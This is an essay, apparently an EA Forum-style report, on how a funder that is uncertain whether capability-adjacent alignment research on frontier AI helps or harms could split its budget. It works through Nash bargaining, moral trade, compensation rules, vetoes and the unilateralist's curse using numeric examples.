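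The rule allows the funder to spend everything on either view's favourite, capability-adjacent or theoretical research, but excludes an even split between them. The even split has an expected value of 1 + 4*p* per unit, which is at most 3.8 within the range, so the shared project always beats it.

The rule can eliminate more options when the range of credences is narrower. If the credence in A lies between 50% and 65%, the shared project beats capability-adjacent research throughout, and only theoretical research and the shared project remain. If it lies between 45% and 55%, only theoretical research remains.

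Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that for most charitable giving the range is so wide that the rule excludes very little. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation. GiveWell estimated that the first could save a young child's life for about $4,500, while the second spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. Saving the life is obviously better if nothing else differs.

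But Mogensen thinks the long-run effects are unknown and much larger than the immediate ones. Saving children may raise the population or, if parents respond by having fewer children, lower it. A larger population may damage the environment or speed up innovation. Any of these effects could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh everything else. He concludes that Make-A-Wish must do more expected good under some reasonable probability function, so someone who follows maximality and cares only about doing the most good is not required to prefer the nets.

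He expects the same of many other comparisons, including those involving work to protect the long-term future from AI. Such work aims directly at the effects that matter most, but nobody can observe whether it succeeds. People rely on intuitions instead, and he thinks these have a poor record.

Mogensen acknowledges that he can't show that a reasonable person's credences must be so spread out, and he relies on the reader sharing that intuition. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to dismiss. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but says he doesn't know how to defend them without playing down the uncertainty.

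The maximality rule has a well-known problem, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet wins $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Another wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but someone with a wide enough range of credences may turn down each bet in turn without breaking the rule. A funder that judges grants one at a time could miss a guaranteed benefit in the same way, which is a reason to assess whole portfolios.

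Other rules avoid this but have drawbacks. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. In the worked budget, with a range of 30% to 70%, this rule selects the shared project, whose value never falls below 4. Mogensen thinks the rule is far too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality, since it makes people act as if the lowest estimate were correct.

Many of the replies to Mogensen reject ranges of credences altogether. Halstead said in a 2019 comment on the EA Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* that it never seems rational to refuse to assign probabilities. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a more recent post, responds to a similar argument by the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni. It compares the argument to radical scepticism and says people should doubt the premises before accepting the conclusion. If a theory implies that nobody can say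 whether starting a nuclear war would be bad in expectation, there is something wrong with the theory.

People who accept probability ranges still disagree about maximality. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests a less demanding rule. A comment on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* defends maximality on the ground that the evidence favours neither option if the admissible probabilities disagree about which is better. The commenter added that this leaves room for other reasons to choose between them. The argument was still going in June 2026, when Tremlett and Aldred offered up to $50,000 for a solution or a decisive critique (*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, 2026).

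The funder choosing between A and B has an easier problem than Mogensen's donor. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness* page distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, unknown effects cancel out, as when stopping to chat with a friend changes the future in ways nobody could predict. In the second, there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Alignment research on frontier models belongs to the second kind, but a few of the reasons for and against it are specific enough to investigate.

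Evidence about the size of the harm could settle whether capability-adjacent research has a positive expected value, even if the credence in A remains vague. If the harm by B's standards is *h* per unit, the expected value is positive once the credence in A exceeds *h*/(10 + *h*). With *h* at 2, the threshold is 17%, so the research does good on average at any credence between 30% and 70%. With *h* at 20, the threshold is 67%, so the research does harm on average across nearly all of that range. A funder who can't narrow the range might still be able to find out whether a particular piece of alignment research makes models much more capable or hardly at all.

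## Bargaining between budgets

A funder who gives each view its own budget could also let the budget managers make deals with each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) shows how this can help people who are completely opposed on an issue. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out, and suggests that they both give to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like. Each would still rather give their own $1,000 to their chosen gun charity than to Oxfam. But they both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam to $1,000 for each side, so they agree.

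Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that differences in people's moral views make possible. He doesn't think it matters whether those differences are more like differences in belief or in desire, because ordinary trade depends on both. Much stock trading happens because people disagree about what shares will be worth. Holders of Views A and B, who disagree mainly about facts, could therefore trade in the same way.

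The two sides don't need equal budgets. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he and Rebecca could each redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could spend his other $9,000 on gun control. They can also disagree about whose campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as good as the other's, then each values the two opposing $1,000 gifts together at $500 given to their own side. They should trade if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side. This is the bar of (*a* − *h*)/2 for a shared project, with *a* at 10 and *h* at 5.

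Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, suggested that a trade may fail when one side is much richer. If one side has £1,000 and the other £1, the richer side may prefer to spend everything on its own cause and accept a little opposition. That is a good reason not to pool all the money, but Ord's partial swap still works because each side could move £1 to the project they both like, and the richer side could spend its other £999 as it pleases.

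### The Moral Marketplace Theory

Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory applies the same idea to the theories that one person, such as Jane, is torn between. As in the fertility case, each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the person's money equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares however they like, and may sign contracts with each other about how to spend them. They care about what happens to the whole budget, not only their own shares.

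Contracts are voluntary, so one goes ahead only if the parties prefer it to the disagreement point, which is what would happen without a contract. In this theory, the disagreement point is the proportional split, with each representative spending their share on their own theory's favourite project. When one of Jane's representatives favours deworming and the other favours soup kitchens, they have nothing to offer each other, so they keep the proportional split. The theory departs from that split only when some other use of the money is a Pareto improvement on it.

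There are often many such improvements, and the representatives will disagree about which to choose. Kaczmarek and colleagues settle this with the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It multiplies together the parties' gains over the disagreement point and chooses the contract with the largest product. A contract that gives two parties gains of 4 each scores 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 scores 12, so the rule tends to favour equal gains.

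Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the outcome.
- Pareto optimality: no other available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: parties with the same scores and the same disagreement point get the same result.
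- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the rule would not have chosen makes no difference.

The fertility case shows how the rule works. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The total utilitarian's score is 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*, and the anti-natalist's is −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. At the disagreement point *f* and *c* are both a half, so both scores are zero and the gains are just the scores. Their product simplifies to

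9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)².

The second term can only reduce the total, so *f* and *c* should be equal. The first term is largest when *m* is 1, so all the money goes to malaria nets, and each representative gets 3 instead of nothing.

If the anti-natalist's scores were all ten times as large, every product would be ten times as large and the nets would still have the largest. The rule therefore doesn't need a common scale for the two theories, unlike the expected-value calculation. It also prevents a theory with a tiny credence from taking over the budget because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

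This is less of an advantage for a funder choosing between Views A and B, because the two views share a scale. If B's holders had good grounds for thinking the danger 30 times as great, that should matter to the funder, but the Nash solution would ignore it.

### A deal in the worked budget

In the worked budget, the even split gives A's holders 500 and B's holders 100. A's holders would refuse to pool everything in the shared project, but they might accept a partial version that lets them keep some of their research.

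Suppose the deal puts *x* units into capability-adjacent research, the rest into the shared project, and nothing into theory. The programme is then worth 400 + 6*x* to A's holders and 400 − 12*x* to B's. A's holders gain if *x* is above about 17, and B's gain if it is below 25. The Nash solution is halfway between these limits, at about 21 units of capability-adjacent research and 79 of the shared project. This split is worth 525 to A's holders and 150 to B's.

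B's holders have given up all of their theoretical research, which A's holders never objected to, and moved 50 units to a shared project that they value at 4 per unit instead of 10, losing 300 by their own standards. In return, A's holders have cut capability-adjacent research by about 29 units, which is worth 350 to B's holders. A's holders have lost 175 from the cut and gained 200 from B's contribution to the shared project.

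### Whether a budget includes the right to do harm

The disagreement point assumes that A's holders may spend their half on work that B's holders think is dangerous. The funder could instead bar each side from funding a project that the other considers harmful, unless the other agrees.

Without a deal, A's holders would then have to spend their half on something else. They would choose the shared project, which they value at 4, over theoretical research, which they value at 0. B's holders would still put their half into theory, which harms nobody. This arrangement is worth 200 by A's standards and 700 by B's.

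No deal improves on this allocation. Moving one unit from the shared project to capability-adjacent research gains 6 for A's holders but loses 12 for B's holders. To compensate B's holders, A's holders would have to move two more units from the shared project to theory, losing 8, which is more than the 6 they gained.

The two rules give the views the same shares, credences and list of projects. Under the first, the funder spends 21 units on capability-adjacent research and B's holders end up with 150. Under the second, the funder spends nothing on that research and B's holders end up with 700. The result depends mostly on whether a budget carries the right to do harm, and much less on the bargaining.

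The choice of rule still matters when the harm is smaller. If the harm by B's standards were 2 per unit, the even split would already be efficient, and A's holders would spend all 50 of their units on capability-adjacent research. Under the consent rule, they could buy consent for some of that research, and the Nash solution would fund about 23 units of it. In this budget, they can buy consent only if the harm is below 5 per unit.

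The choice between free spending and the consent rule matters much less when each side considers the other's favoured work harmful. If B's holders favoured a campaign to slow the labs, and theoretical research were not an option, both sides would agree to fund the shared project under free spending and would have to fund it under the consent rule, so each would get 400 either way.

A single funder's representatives are only a way of thinking about its own uncertainty, so there is no fact about what would happen without a deal. The funder has to decide what they are entitled to. Between two separate foundations, free spending is the disagreement point, because a foundation that holds View A can legally fund alignment research on frontier models whatever the other thinks. The single funder doesn't have to use the same disagreement point.

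### Other disagreement points

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers three other starting points. At the "anti-utopia" point, each view gets the worst result available by its own standards. The "random dictator" point is a lottery in which each view's chance of controlling the whole decision equals the credence in it. The third point is fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The paper doesn't settle on one, but suggests choosing whichever leads to a satisfactory theory.

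Their version of the Nash solution raises each view's gain to the power of the credence in that view before multiplying, so that a view with more credence counts for more. At 50% credence in each view, this selects the same option as the ordinary version. In the worked budget, the starting points lead to the following results:

| If there is no deal | Value to A and B without a deal | Nash solution | Total by A's standards | Total by B's standards |
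|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side spends its half freely | 500, 100 | 21 capability-adjacent, 79 shared | 525 | 150 |
| A coin toss decides who spends everything (random dictator) | 500, 100 on average | 21 capability-adjacent, 79 shared | 525 | 150 |
| Each view gets its worst result (anti-utopia) | 0, −800 | 17 capability-adjacent, 83 shared | 500 | 200 |
| The funder spends nothing | 0, 0 | 83 shared, 17 theoretical | 333 | 500 |
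| Nobody funds harm without consent | 200, 700 | 50 shared, 50 theoretical | 200 | 700 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a weakness of the anti-utopia point with a grant-maker who receives four applications. One of them, for cruel and pointless experiments on rats, is bad on one view and worthless on the other, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the other three. But it lowers the worst available result for the view on which the rats matter, and this can change the bargain.

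The same thing can happen in the worked budget. Suppose someone seeks funding for a project worth nothing to A's holders and −50 per unit to B's. The worst result for B's holders falls from −800 to −5,000. Any deal now counts as a large gain for them, and the Nash solution puts all 100 units into capability-adjacent research. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking the worst result only from Pareto-optimal options, which excludes the new project.

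They had two more serious objections to bargaining. One is that the Nash solution avoids leaving either view with a small expected gain, but makes no distinction between a safe option and a gamble with the same expected gains. It therefore rates an even split no higher than tossing a coin and giving the whole budget to the winner. They doubted that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. In the worked budget, the split and the toss both have an expected value of 500 by A's standards and 100 by B's. A funder who would be appalled by the toss must have some reason for splitting that this kind of bargaining doesn't capture.

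The second objection is that the result depends on how many decisions the parties bargain over at once. For example, suppose Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory that cares mostly about the second choice and a common-sense theory that cares mostly about the first. If the theories bargain over both choices together, each gets its way where it cares most, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If they bargain over each choice separately, she tosses a coin each time.

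Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought any decision about how much to include in the bargain would be arbitrary unless it covered everything the person would ever do, which is impractical. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover whatever plans the person can decide on now. Jenny should therefore settle both choices together, since she easily can.

A foundation can likewise decide on a year's grants at once. If it instead compares capability-adjacent research with theory in one meeting and considers the shared project in another, the representatives have nothing to trade.

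Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule. They thought the best argument against that conclusion was that bargaining better resists being dominated by views with tiny credences and huge stakes. They were more favourable to bargaining in the 2024 version of their paper, where they wrote that "neither is it clearly inferior".

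### The property-rights version

Before he worked with Kaczmarek and Plant, Lloyd developed a closely related theory in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. He compares being torn between moral theories to an economy in which people want incompatible things, and society gives them property rights and lets them trade. Similarly, each theory gets an agent who owns a share of the person's resources and can use it as she sees fit.

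Lloyd doesn't use the Nash solution, because some moral theories don't treat risk as it requires. He considers the Pareto optimal deals that everyone likes at least as much as the disagreement point. He then imagines each agent starting with a list of only her favourite deals and steadily adding less attractive ones until one deal appears on every list. In the worked budget, A's holders start at 25 units of capability-adjacent research and add lower amounts, while B's start at about 17 and add higher ones. The first deal on both lists is 21 units, which is also the Nash solution.

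Under his theory, agents care how others use their own resources, but objecting to a harmful use gives them no claim to stop it. In one illustration, someone wants to tell a newspaper embarrassing things about another person's private life. That person can offer money for a nondisclosure agreement, and the gossip will sign if the money is worth more than the pleasure of telling. B's holders are in the same position as the person paying for silence.

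Lloyd's example applies only if the gossip isn't legally defamation, because otherwise there would be no right to sell. Real systems of property restrict what owners can do to other people. Landowners, for example, generally can't flood the farm next door and then charge the neighbour to stop. The comparison with a market therefore doesn't show that a budget must include the right to do harm, and a funder could accept property rights between views and still use the consent rule.

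His theory also gives the agents a reason to seek evidence. Each agent is certain that her own theory is true, so each expects a reliable test to prove her right and give her the whole budget. In the worked budget, A's holders would expect to go from 525 under the bargain to 1,000, and B's holders from 150 to 1,000. Both would vote to pay for the test, even if it cost 400 by each side's standards. They can't both be right, but the result is sensible, because a funder that maximised expected value would pay up to 500 for the same test. No such test exists for Views A and B, but partial evidence about how much harm a kind of research does could be valuable for the same reason.

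### Gaining from the power to do harm

When each side may spend freely, a view's holders can get a better deal because their work is more harmful by the other side's standards. In the worked budget, the Nash solution changes as follows when only the harm changes:

| Harm per unit by B's standards | Units of capability-adjacent research | Total by A's standards | Total by B's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
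| 0 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 21 | 525 | 150 |
| 20 | 27 | 563 | −250 |

A's holders believe the same things about their research in every row, but they do better in the lower rows because B's holders want more strongly to stop them. The funder also pays for more of A's research when the harm is 20 than when it is 8, which seems perverse.

B's holders could use the same kind of pressure. Suppose they think a campaign to slow the labs would be as valuable as theoretical research, at 10 per unit, while A's holders think it would do 8 of harm per unit. If B's holders say they will spend their half on theory unless there is a deal, they end up with 150. If they say they will spend it on the campaign, the disagreement point falls to 100 for A's holders, and the Nash solution becomes about 88 units of the shared project and 12 of theory. That is worth 475 to B's holders and 350 to A's. The threat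 of the campaign more than triples what B's holders get, even though nobody ever runs it.

The Moral Marketplace Theory limits threats by setting the disagreement point at whatever each view actually recommends. If B's holders valued the campaign at 9 and theory work at 10, they couldn't threaten to fund the campaign, because their fallback would be theory work. But this doesn't help when a view's holders sincerely prefer the project the other side considers harmful, as A's holders do.

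Leverage can become extreme if the harm doesn't shrink with the budget. In the earlier case, publishing any capability-adjacent method causes B's holders a loss of 400. At a 1% credence in View A, its holders control one unit and can still cause that whole loss. The Nash solution is to abandon the research, put 35 units into the shared project and spend the other 65 on theory. A's holders end up with 142, having used their 1% of the budget to determine how more than a third of it is spent.

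The weighted version of the rule largely prevents this. Raising each gain to the power of the credence sends only about 3 units to the shared project and leaves A's holders with 13. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard the difference between the two versions as unimportant for their purposes, and Lloyd thinks the weighted one is poorly motivated. His view has some support, since the credences already determine how much money each side controls. But when a small budget can do a great deal of harm, the choice of version largely determines the outcome.

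Weighting is not a complete defence either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a view with 1% credence can still win outright if having no deal would be bad enough for the other view. Suppose there are two options, and each view prefers a different one by one point. If having no deal would be 200 points worse for the 99% view than its less preferred option, and no worse for the 1% view than its own less preferred option, the weighted rule selects the option that the 1% view prefers.

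Ord worried about a similar problem among individuals. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thought such behaviour could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but wouldn't make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. A single funder can address the problem more simply, by ignoring any harmful project that appears only after the bargaining starts or by refusing to count harm as a source of bargaining power.

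### Who pays when the harm runs one way

B's holders might object that they have to pay to reduce a harm they didn't cause. In the Nash deal they give up their whole research programme and still have to accept 21 units of the work they fear. Bargaining also helps them little as the funder's credence in A rises. Without it, they would rather the funder spent nothing once that credence passes about 56%, and bargaining raises this threshold only to about 58%.

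A's holders can reasonably reply that the harm is imaginary, and that the consent rule takes away the work they value most because of someone else's mistaken view. At 75% credence in View A, the rule gives 75 units to the shared project and 25 to theory. A funder who thinks A is three times as likely as B would therefore spend nothing on the research that A's holders recommend.

The expected-value calculation can help judge between these complaints. At 50% credence in View A, the consent rule is worth 450 on average and the deal under free spending is worth about 338. At 75%, the consent rule is worth about 363 and the deal about 491. The two are worth the same at roughly 65%. At least with these numbers, a funder who is close to evenly divided should therefore be reluctant to give its budget-holders a right to do harm, and one who strongly favours View A should be more willing.

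A funder that could make that comparison could skip the bargaining and choose the best project directly, which would be worth 500 at 50% credence and 550 at 75%. Bargaining makes more sense when the money belongs to different people, or when the funder doesn't trust its own estimates enough to base the whole decision on them.

### Keeping to a deal

A funder that holds all the budgets can write the deal into its annual plan and refuse any grant that breaks it. It must first decide what each side may do without a deal, because budget-holders who expect to negotiate will argue for whichever starting point suits them. It also needs its own estimates of harm, because B's holders can gain by misstating it. If each side may spend freely, B's holders do better by understating the harm. If they claim it is 6 per unit when they believe it is 8, they seem to need a deal less, and they get one worth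 180 to them instead of 150. Under the consent rule, they have a reason to exaggerate the harm, because they can then demand more in return for their permission.

Deals that last several years are harder, even for a single funder, but they can be very valuable. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories control equal shares of 100 units in each of two periods, and each cares most about a different period. Acting alone, they get 750 each. If one controls all the money in the first period and the other all of it in the second, they get 1,100 each.

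But Lloyd thinks a person shouldn't be bound by beliefs they have since abandoned, so an agent's rights under an old contract should shrink if the person's credence in that agent's theory falls. On this view, the funder should do what the agents would have agreed to if the funder had always had its present beliefs and evidence. This is reasonable for someone's private morality, but risky for the side that makes its concession first. Suppose B's holders accept a year of capability-adjacent research in return for a year of theory. If the funder then becomes more confident in View A, B's holders may lose some of the promised theory, and the published research can't be withdrawn. A funder could reduce this risk by funding both in the same year.

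Separate funders also have to trust each other. Ord gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in exchange for her friend Paul giving up meat. One problem he identifies is that each needs to know the other is keeping the promise. As friends, they can ask each other once a year and end the deal if the answer is no. Strangers could ask for receipts, or put money in escrow with a third party who would keep it if they cheated.

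It also helps if people are reluctant to break promises. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, a person should break the deal if nobody could enforce it and cheating wouldn't harm their reputation. This may be a problem among funders who care mainly about outcomes, though they are likely to deal with one another repeatedly and have reputations to protect.

The second problem is harder to solve. Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know that himself. Ord thinks contract law can't help here, and that the problem is smallest when the deal covers a short period, such as a year, and the parties know each other well. Suppose a foundation that holds View B offers to support a shared project if a foundation that holds View A cancels a research programme. The View B foundation needs to know that the programme would otherwise have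 gone ahead, but the View A foundation has a reason to announce ambitious plans just before the negotiation.

Very few institutions exist to help with this. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republican and Democratic parties and send the matched money to charities instead. Any surplus would have gone to the party that raised more. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for legal advice, but the commissioners split three to three, and the site closed before anyone could trade. Ord saw no obstacle to a similar site for causes other than elections. Donors could state an exchange rate, such as giving up one dollar for every 80 cents the other side gives up.

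AI funders would face a further difficulty that Rebecca and Christopher don't have. If a frontier lab or a third foundation pays for the research that A's foundation has agreed to drop, B's foundation will have given up its own projects for nothing, so it would need to find out how likely that is before agreeing to a deal.

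## Compensation, vetoes and votes against

When each side may spend freely, the side doing harm can bargain for something in return for stopping. A funder can instead write limits on harm into its own rules. It can require each view's holders to make up for any damage they do by the other view's standards, let them block projects they consider harmful, or let them vote against projects as well as for them.

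### Hedged portfolios

Repair works like hedging, where an investor buys one asset to cover possible losses on another. Effective altruists have discussed an example in which a donor can help people in poverty, farmed animals or wild animals. The effects are uncertain, so the example gives each one a range. Poverty work might harm farmed animals, for instance, because people with more money often eat more meat. The value of one unit of money is:

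| | To people | To farmed animals | To wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people in poverty | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Helping farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| Helping wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| One, four and five units of these together | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each of the three interventions might harm somebody, but the mix in the last row has a net benefit in every column even in the worst case. For farmed animals, the worst case is −300 from the poverty work, +400 from four units of farmed animal work and −50 from five units of wild animal work, for a total of +50.

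A critic of the example pointed out that the mix is unnecessary if the donor can add the columns together. The worst total for the mix is 10 + 50 + 50 = 110, which is also the sum of what each intervention contributes in its own worst case: −250 from poverty work, −40 from farmed animal work and +400 from wild animal work. A sum can be positive only if at least one of its terms is, so any mix that is safe in every column must contain an intervention that does good overall in its own worst case. Here that is the wild animal work, which is worth at least 80 per unit, so ten units of it would be worth at least 800.

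The example's author agreed but replied that donors can't always add the columns, because they may not know how much an animal's suffering matters compared with a person's. This seems right, since the critic's proof works for any fixed set of weights, but the intervention it picks out depends on the weights. If animals count for a hundredth as much as in the sum above, poverty work is worth at least 96.5 per unit and wild animal work might do harm, whereas the mix does good whatever the weights are.

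For a funder choosing between Views A and B, the columns are the two views and the weights are its credences in them. Some projects in the worked budget are safe in both columns, since the shared project is worth 4 on either view and theoretical research never does harm. The funder can therefore find something worth funding without a hedge, which is useful only for letting A's holders do some of their own research without leaving B's holders worse off.

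### Paying for harm in kind

By View B's standards, a unit of capability-adjacent research does 8 of harm and a unit of theoretical research does 10 of good. The funder could therefore require A's holders to fund 0.8 units of theory for every unit of their own research. Their 50 units would pay for 27.8 units of research and 22.2 of theory. B's holders would put their own 50 units into theory, bringing the total to 72.2. The programme would be worth 278 by A's standards and 500 by B's, the same value for B's holders as if A's holders had spent all 50 of their units on research and it had been harmless.

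A's holders would rather compensate B's holders with the shared project than with theory, because they value the shared project at 4 per unit and theory at nothing. Two units of the shared project also make up for the harm from one unit of research. If A's holders spend 16.7 units on research and 33.3 on the shared project, they get 300 and B's holders still get 500. The funder should therefore specify how much harm A's holders must repair and let them choose how.

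Both sides could then gain more by trading. If they start from 300 and 500, the Nash solution puts 79 units into the shared project and 21 into theory, which is worth 317 to A's holders and 525 to B's. A's holders would agree to drop their research entirely because at this point, with the cost of repairing its harm included, it is worth less to them than a larger shared project.

The funder has to impose the repair rule. The conflict in the worked budget is one-sided, so A's holders gain nothing from a general practice of repairing harm, and under the rule they lose 200 compared with the even split.

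B's holders have the same reason to exaggerate as under the consent rule. If they claim the harm is 16 per unit when they believe it is 8, A's holders must fund four units of the shared project for each unit of research and can afford only 10 units of research. B's holders then end up with 580 by their true estimates. Honest uncertainty has a similar effect. If the harm could be anything from 2 to 20 and the funder wants to be certain of repairing it, A's holders must fund five units of the shared project for each unit of research, which leaves them about 8 units of research.

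### Lost time and catastrophe

B's holders object to capability-adjacent research mainly because it uses up time, so the closest repair would be to win back time. A's holders could fund a campaign to slow the labs, but they consider such a campaign harmful. If they count its harm as 8 per unit and B's holders value it at 10 per unit, each unit of research needs 0.8 units of campaigning to offset it. For every 1.8 units spent, A's holders then gain 10 from the research and lose 6.4 from the campaign, a net gain of 2 per unit. That is half what the shared project gives them, so they would never choose this repair.

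Theoretical research is a poor substitute for time because it takes time to do. A theory that would have been ready in fifteen years is worth little if dangerous systems arrive in ten. Suppose that any programme of capability-adjacent research, however small, reduces the value of theory from 10 per unit to 8, on top of the harm already counted. B's holders would then lose 100 on the 50 units of theory they fund themselves. If A's holders compensated them entirely in theory, they would have to fund 12.5 units of it before starting their own research, and then another unit for each unit of that research. Their research would fall from 27.8 units to about 19. Theory is least reliable as compensation when B's holders are most right, because the danger is then closest.

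A funder can compensate for raising the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, but only beforehand, because nobody would be left to compensate afterwards. If it funds one project that raises the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point and another that lowers it by the same amount, everyone is as safe as before. In one respect this is better compensation than a meat eater donating to an animal charity, because the second project protects the same people the first put at risk, while the donation helps different animals from the ones harmed.

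This reasoning assumes that only the total risk matters. Some moral theories have rules against endangering people, and protecting people in another way doesn't make up for breaking them. A holder of View B who thinks helping to build dangerous systems is wrong in itself would refuse the compensation, but someone who objects to the research only because of its effects has no such reason to refuse.

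The order of events matters more, because once a lab has adopted a published method, nobody can withdraw it if the theory meant to compensate for it fails. A cautious funder would pay for the compensating work first and release the research money as results came in. Some supporters of hedging accept compensation that comes later or from someone else, but later compensation is a poor option when the harm is lost time.

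If a funder leaves compensation to others, it has to decide whose spending counts. Suppose that other funders spend 1,000 units on capability-adjacent research and 100 on theory, which together are worth −7,000 by B's standards. A funder with 100 units that wanted the whole field to do good by both views' standards would have to spend everything on theory, B's favourite project, and would still raise the total only to −6,000. The source of the animal example expresses doubt that a donor has any basic reason to judge a whole community's spending rather than its own. On that approach, the funder only has to make up for the harm its own grants do.

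### Vetoes

A stricter rule is to refuse any project that a view with enough credence considers harmful. In the worked budget this gives the same result as the consent rule, 200 by A's standards and 700 by B's. The two rules would differ if the harm were 2 per unit instead of 8. A's holders could then get consent for some of their research by compensating B's holders, but a veto would still allow none of it.

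The unilateralist's curse is the best-known reason to want such a rule. Suppose five funders could each pay for a harmful project, and each independently has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one funds it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize. The funder that goes ahead may be careful and well-intentioned, but it is probably the one that most overestimated the project.

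If all five funders have to approve, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead falls to 0.03%. But the curse then applies to vetoes. If each funder has a 20% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one, there is a 67% chance that somebody blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors give an example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he stays there. People who block a project may well believe that they are serving the common good. When the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would impede peace talks.

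With five funders who each make independent mistakes 20% of the time, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Approvals needed | Chance a harmful project goes ahead | Chance a good project doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 0.03% |
| Two | 26% | 0.7% |
| Three | 6% | 6% |
| Four | 0.7% | 26% |
| Five | 0.03% | 67% |

With five voters, a simple majority is best if funding a harmful project and rejecting a good one are equally bad and equally likely to arise. If half of all proposals are harmful and a harmful project does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, requiring four approvals works best. The average loss is then about half what it would be under either a simple majority or a unanimity rule.

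These figures depend on funders making mistakes independently, but funders who share a view don't. If five funders all hold View A and View A is wrong, they will all misjudge the same project, so requiring more approvals among them gives no protection. The result of a vote across both camps depends mainly on how many funders each camp has.

Who gets a vote matters for the same reason. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. This applies strongly to alignment research on frontier models, since people who think the labs are dangerous are less likely to join them. A vote among teams with access to the best models would therefore leave out many holders of View B.

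Funders can also protect against the unilateralist's curse without voting. A funder can ask how good a project would be if every other funder had looked at it and declined, and act only if it still seems worthwhile. Bostrom and his co-authors calculate how cautious this should make people in a simple case where the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly objects to the idea that the curse afflicts any group of agents, however they reason.

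But this advice is hard to follow when the disagreement is about a whole view of AI risk. A funder that holds View A already knows that holders of View B would refuse to fund the research, and has already decided that they are wrong. It learns nothing new when they decline, except that it may have dismissed them too quickly.

Bostrom and his co-authors also doubt that discouraging lone action would have been good for the world historically, because important progress has often come from dissidents whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the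 curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. A veto also need not be permanent. In 1974 a group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines under which the work could resume.

Allowing vetoes also means assuming that doing nothing is harmless. A's holders would say that if nobody studies frontier models, the labs will release them with faults that research would have fixed, and people will be hurt. If they could count the harm done by refusing a grant, they could veto B's veto. The same assumption underlies the hedging example, where a portfolio counts as safe if it is better than spending nothing. The example's author admitted that this is an odd standard for people who judge actions by their results,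 because it gives spending nothing a special status.

### Between a veto and a free hand

A funder could limit vetoes to views that meet a minimum credence. This stops a view with 1% credence from blocking everything, but a small change in credence can then take a view's holders from one of their better results to one of their worst. Suppose the minimum is 20%. When the funder's credence in View A is 79%, View B's holders can still use their veto, and the programme is worth 316 by A's standards and 526 by B's. At 81% they lose the veto, and the programme is worth 810 by A's standards and −458 by B's.

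A single minimum also doesn't account for the size of the harm. A 20% minimum matches the expected-value calculation only if the harm is 40 per unit. At 8 per unit the right minimum is 56%, and at 2 it is 83%. A funder that always used 20% would block a lot of research that is probably worth doing.

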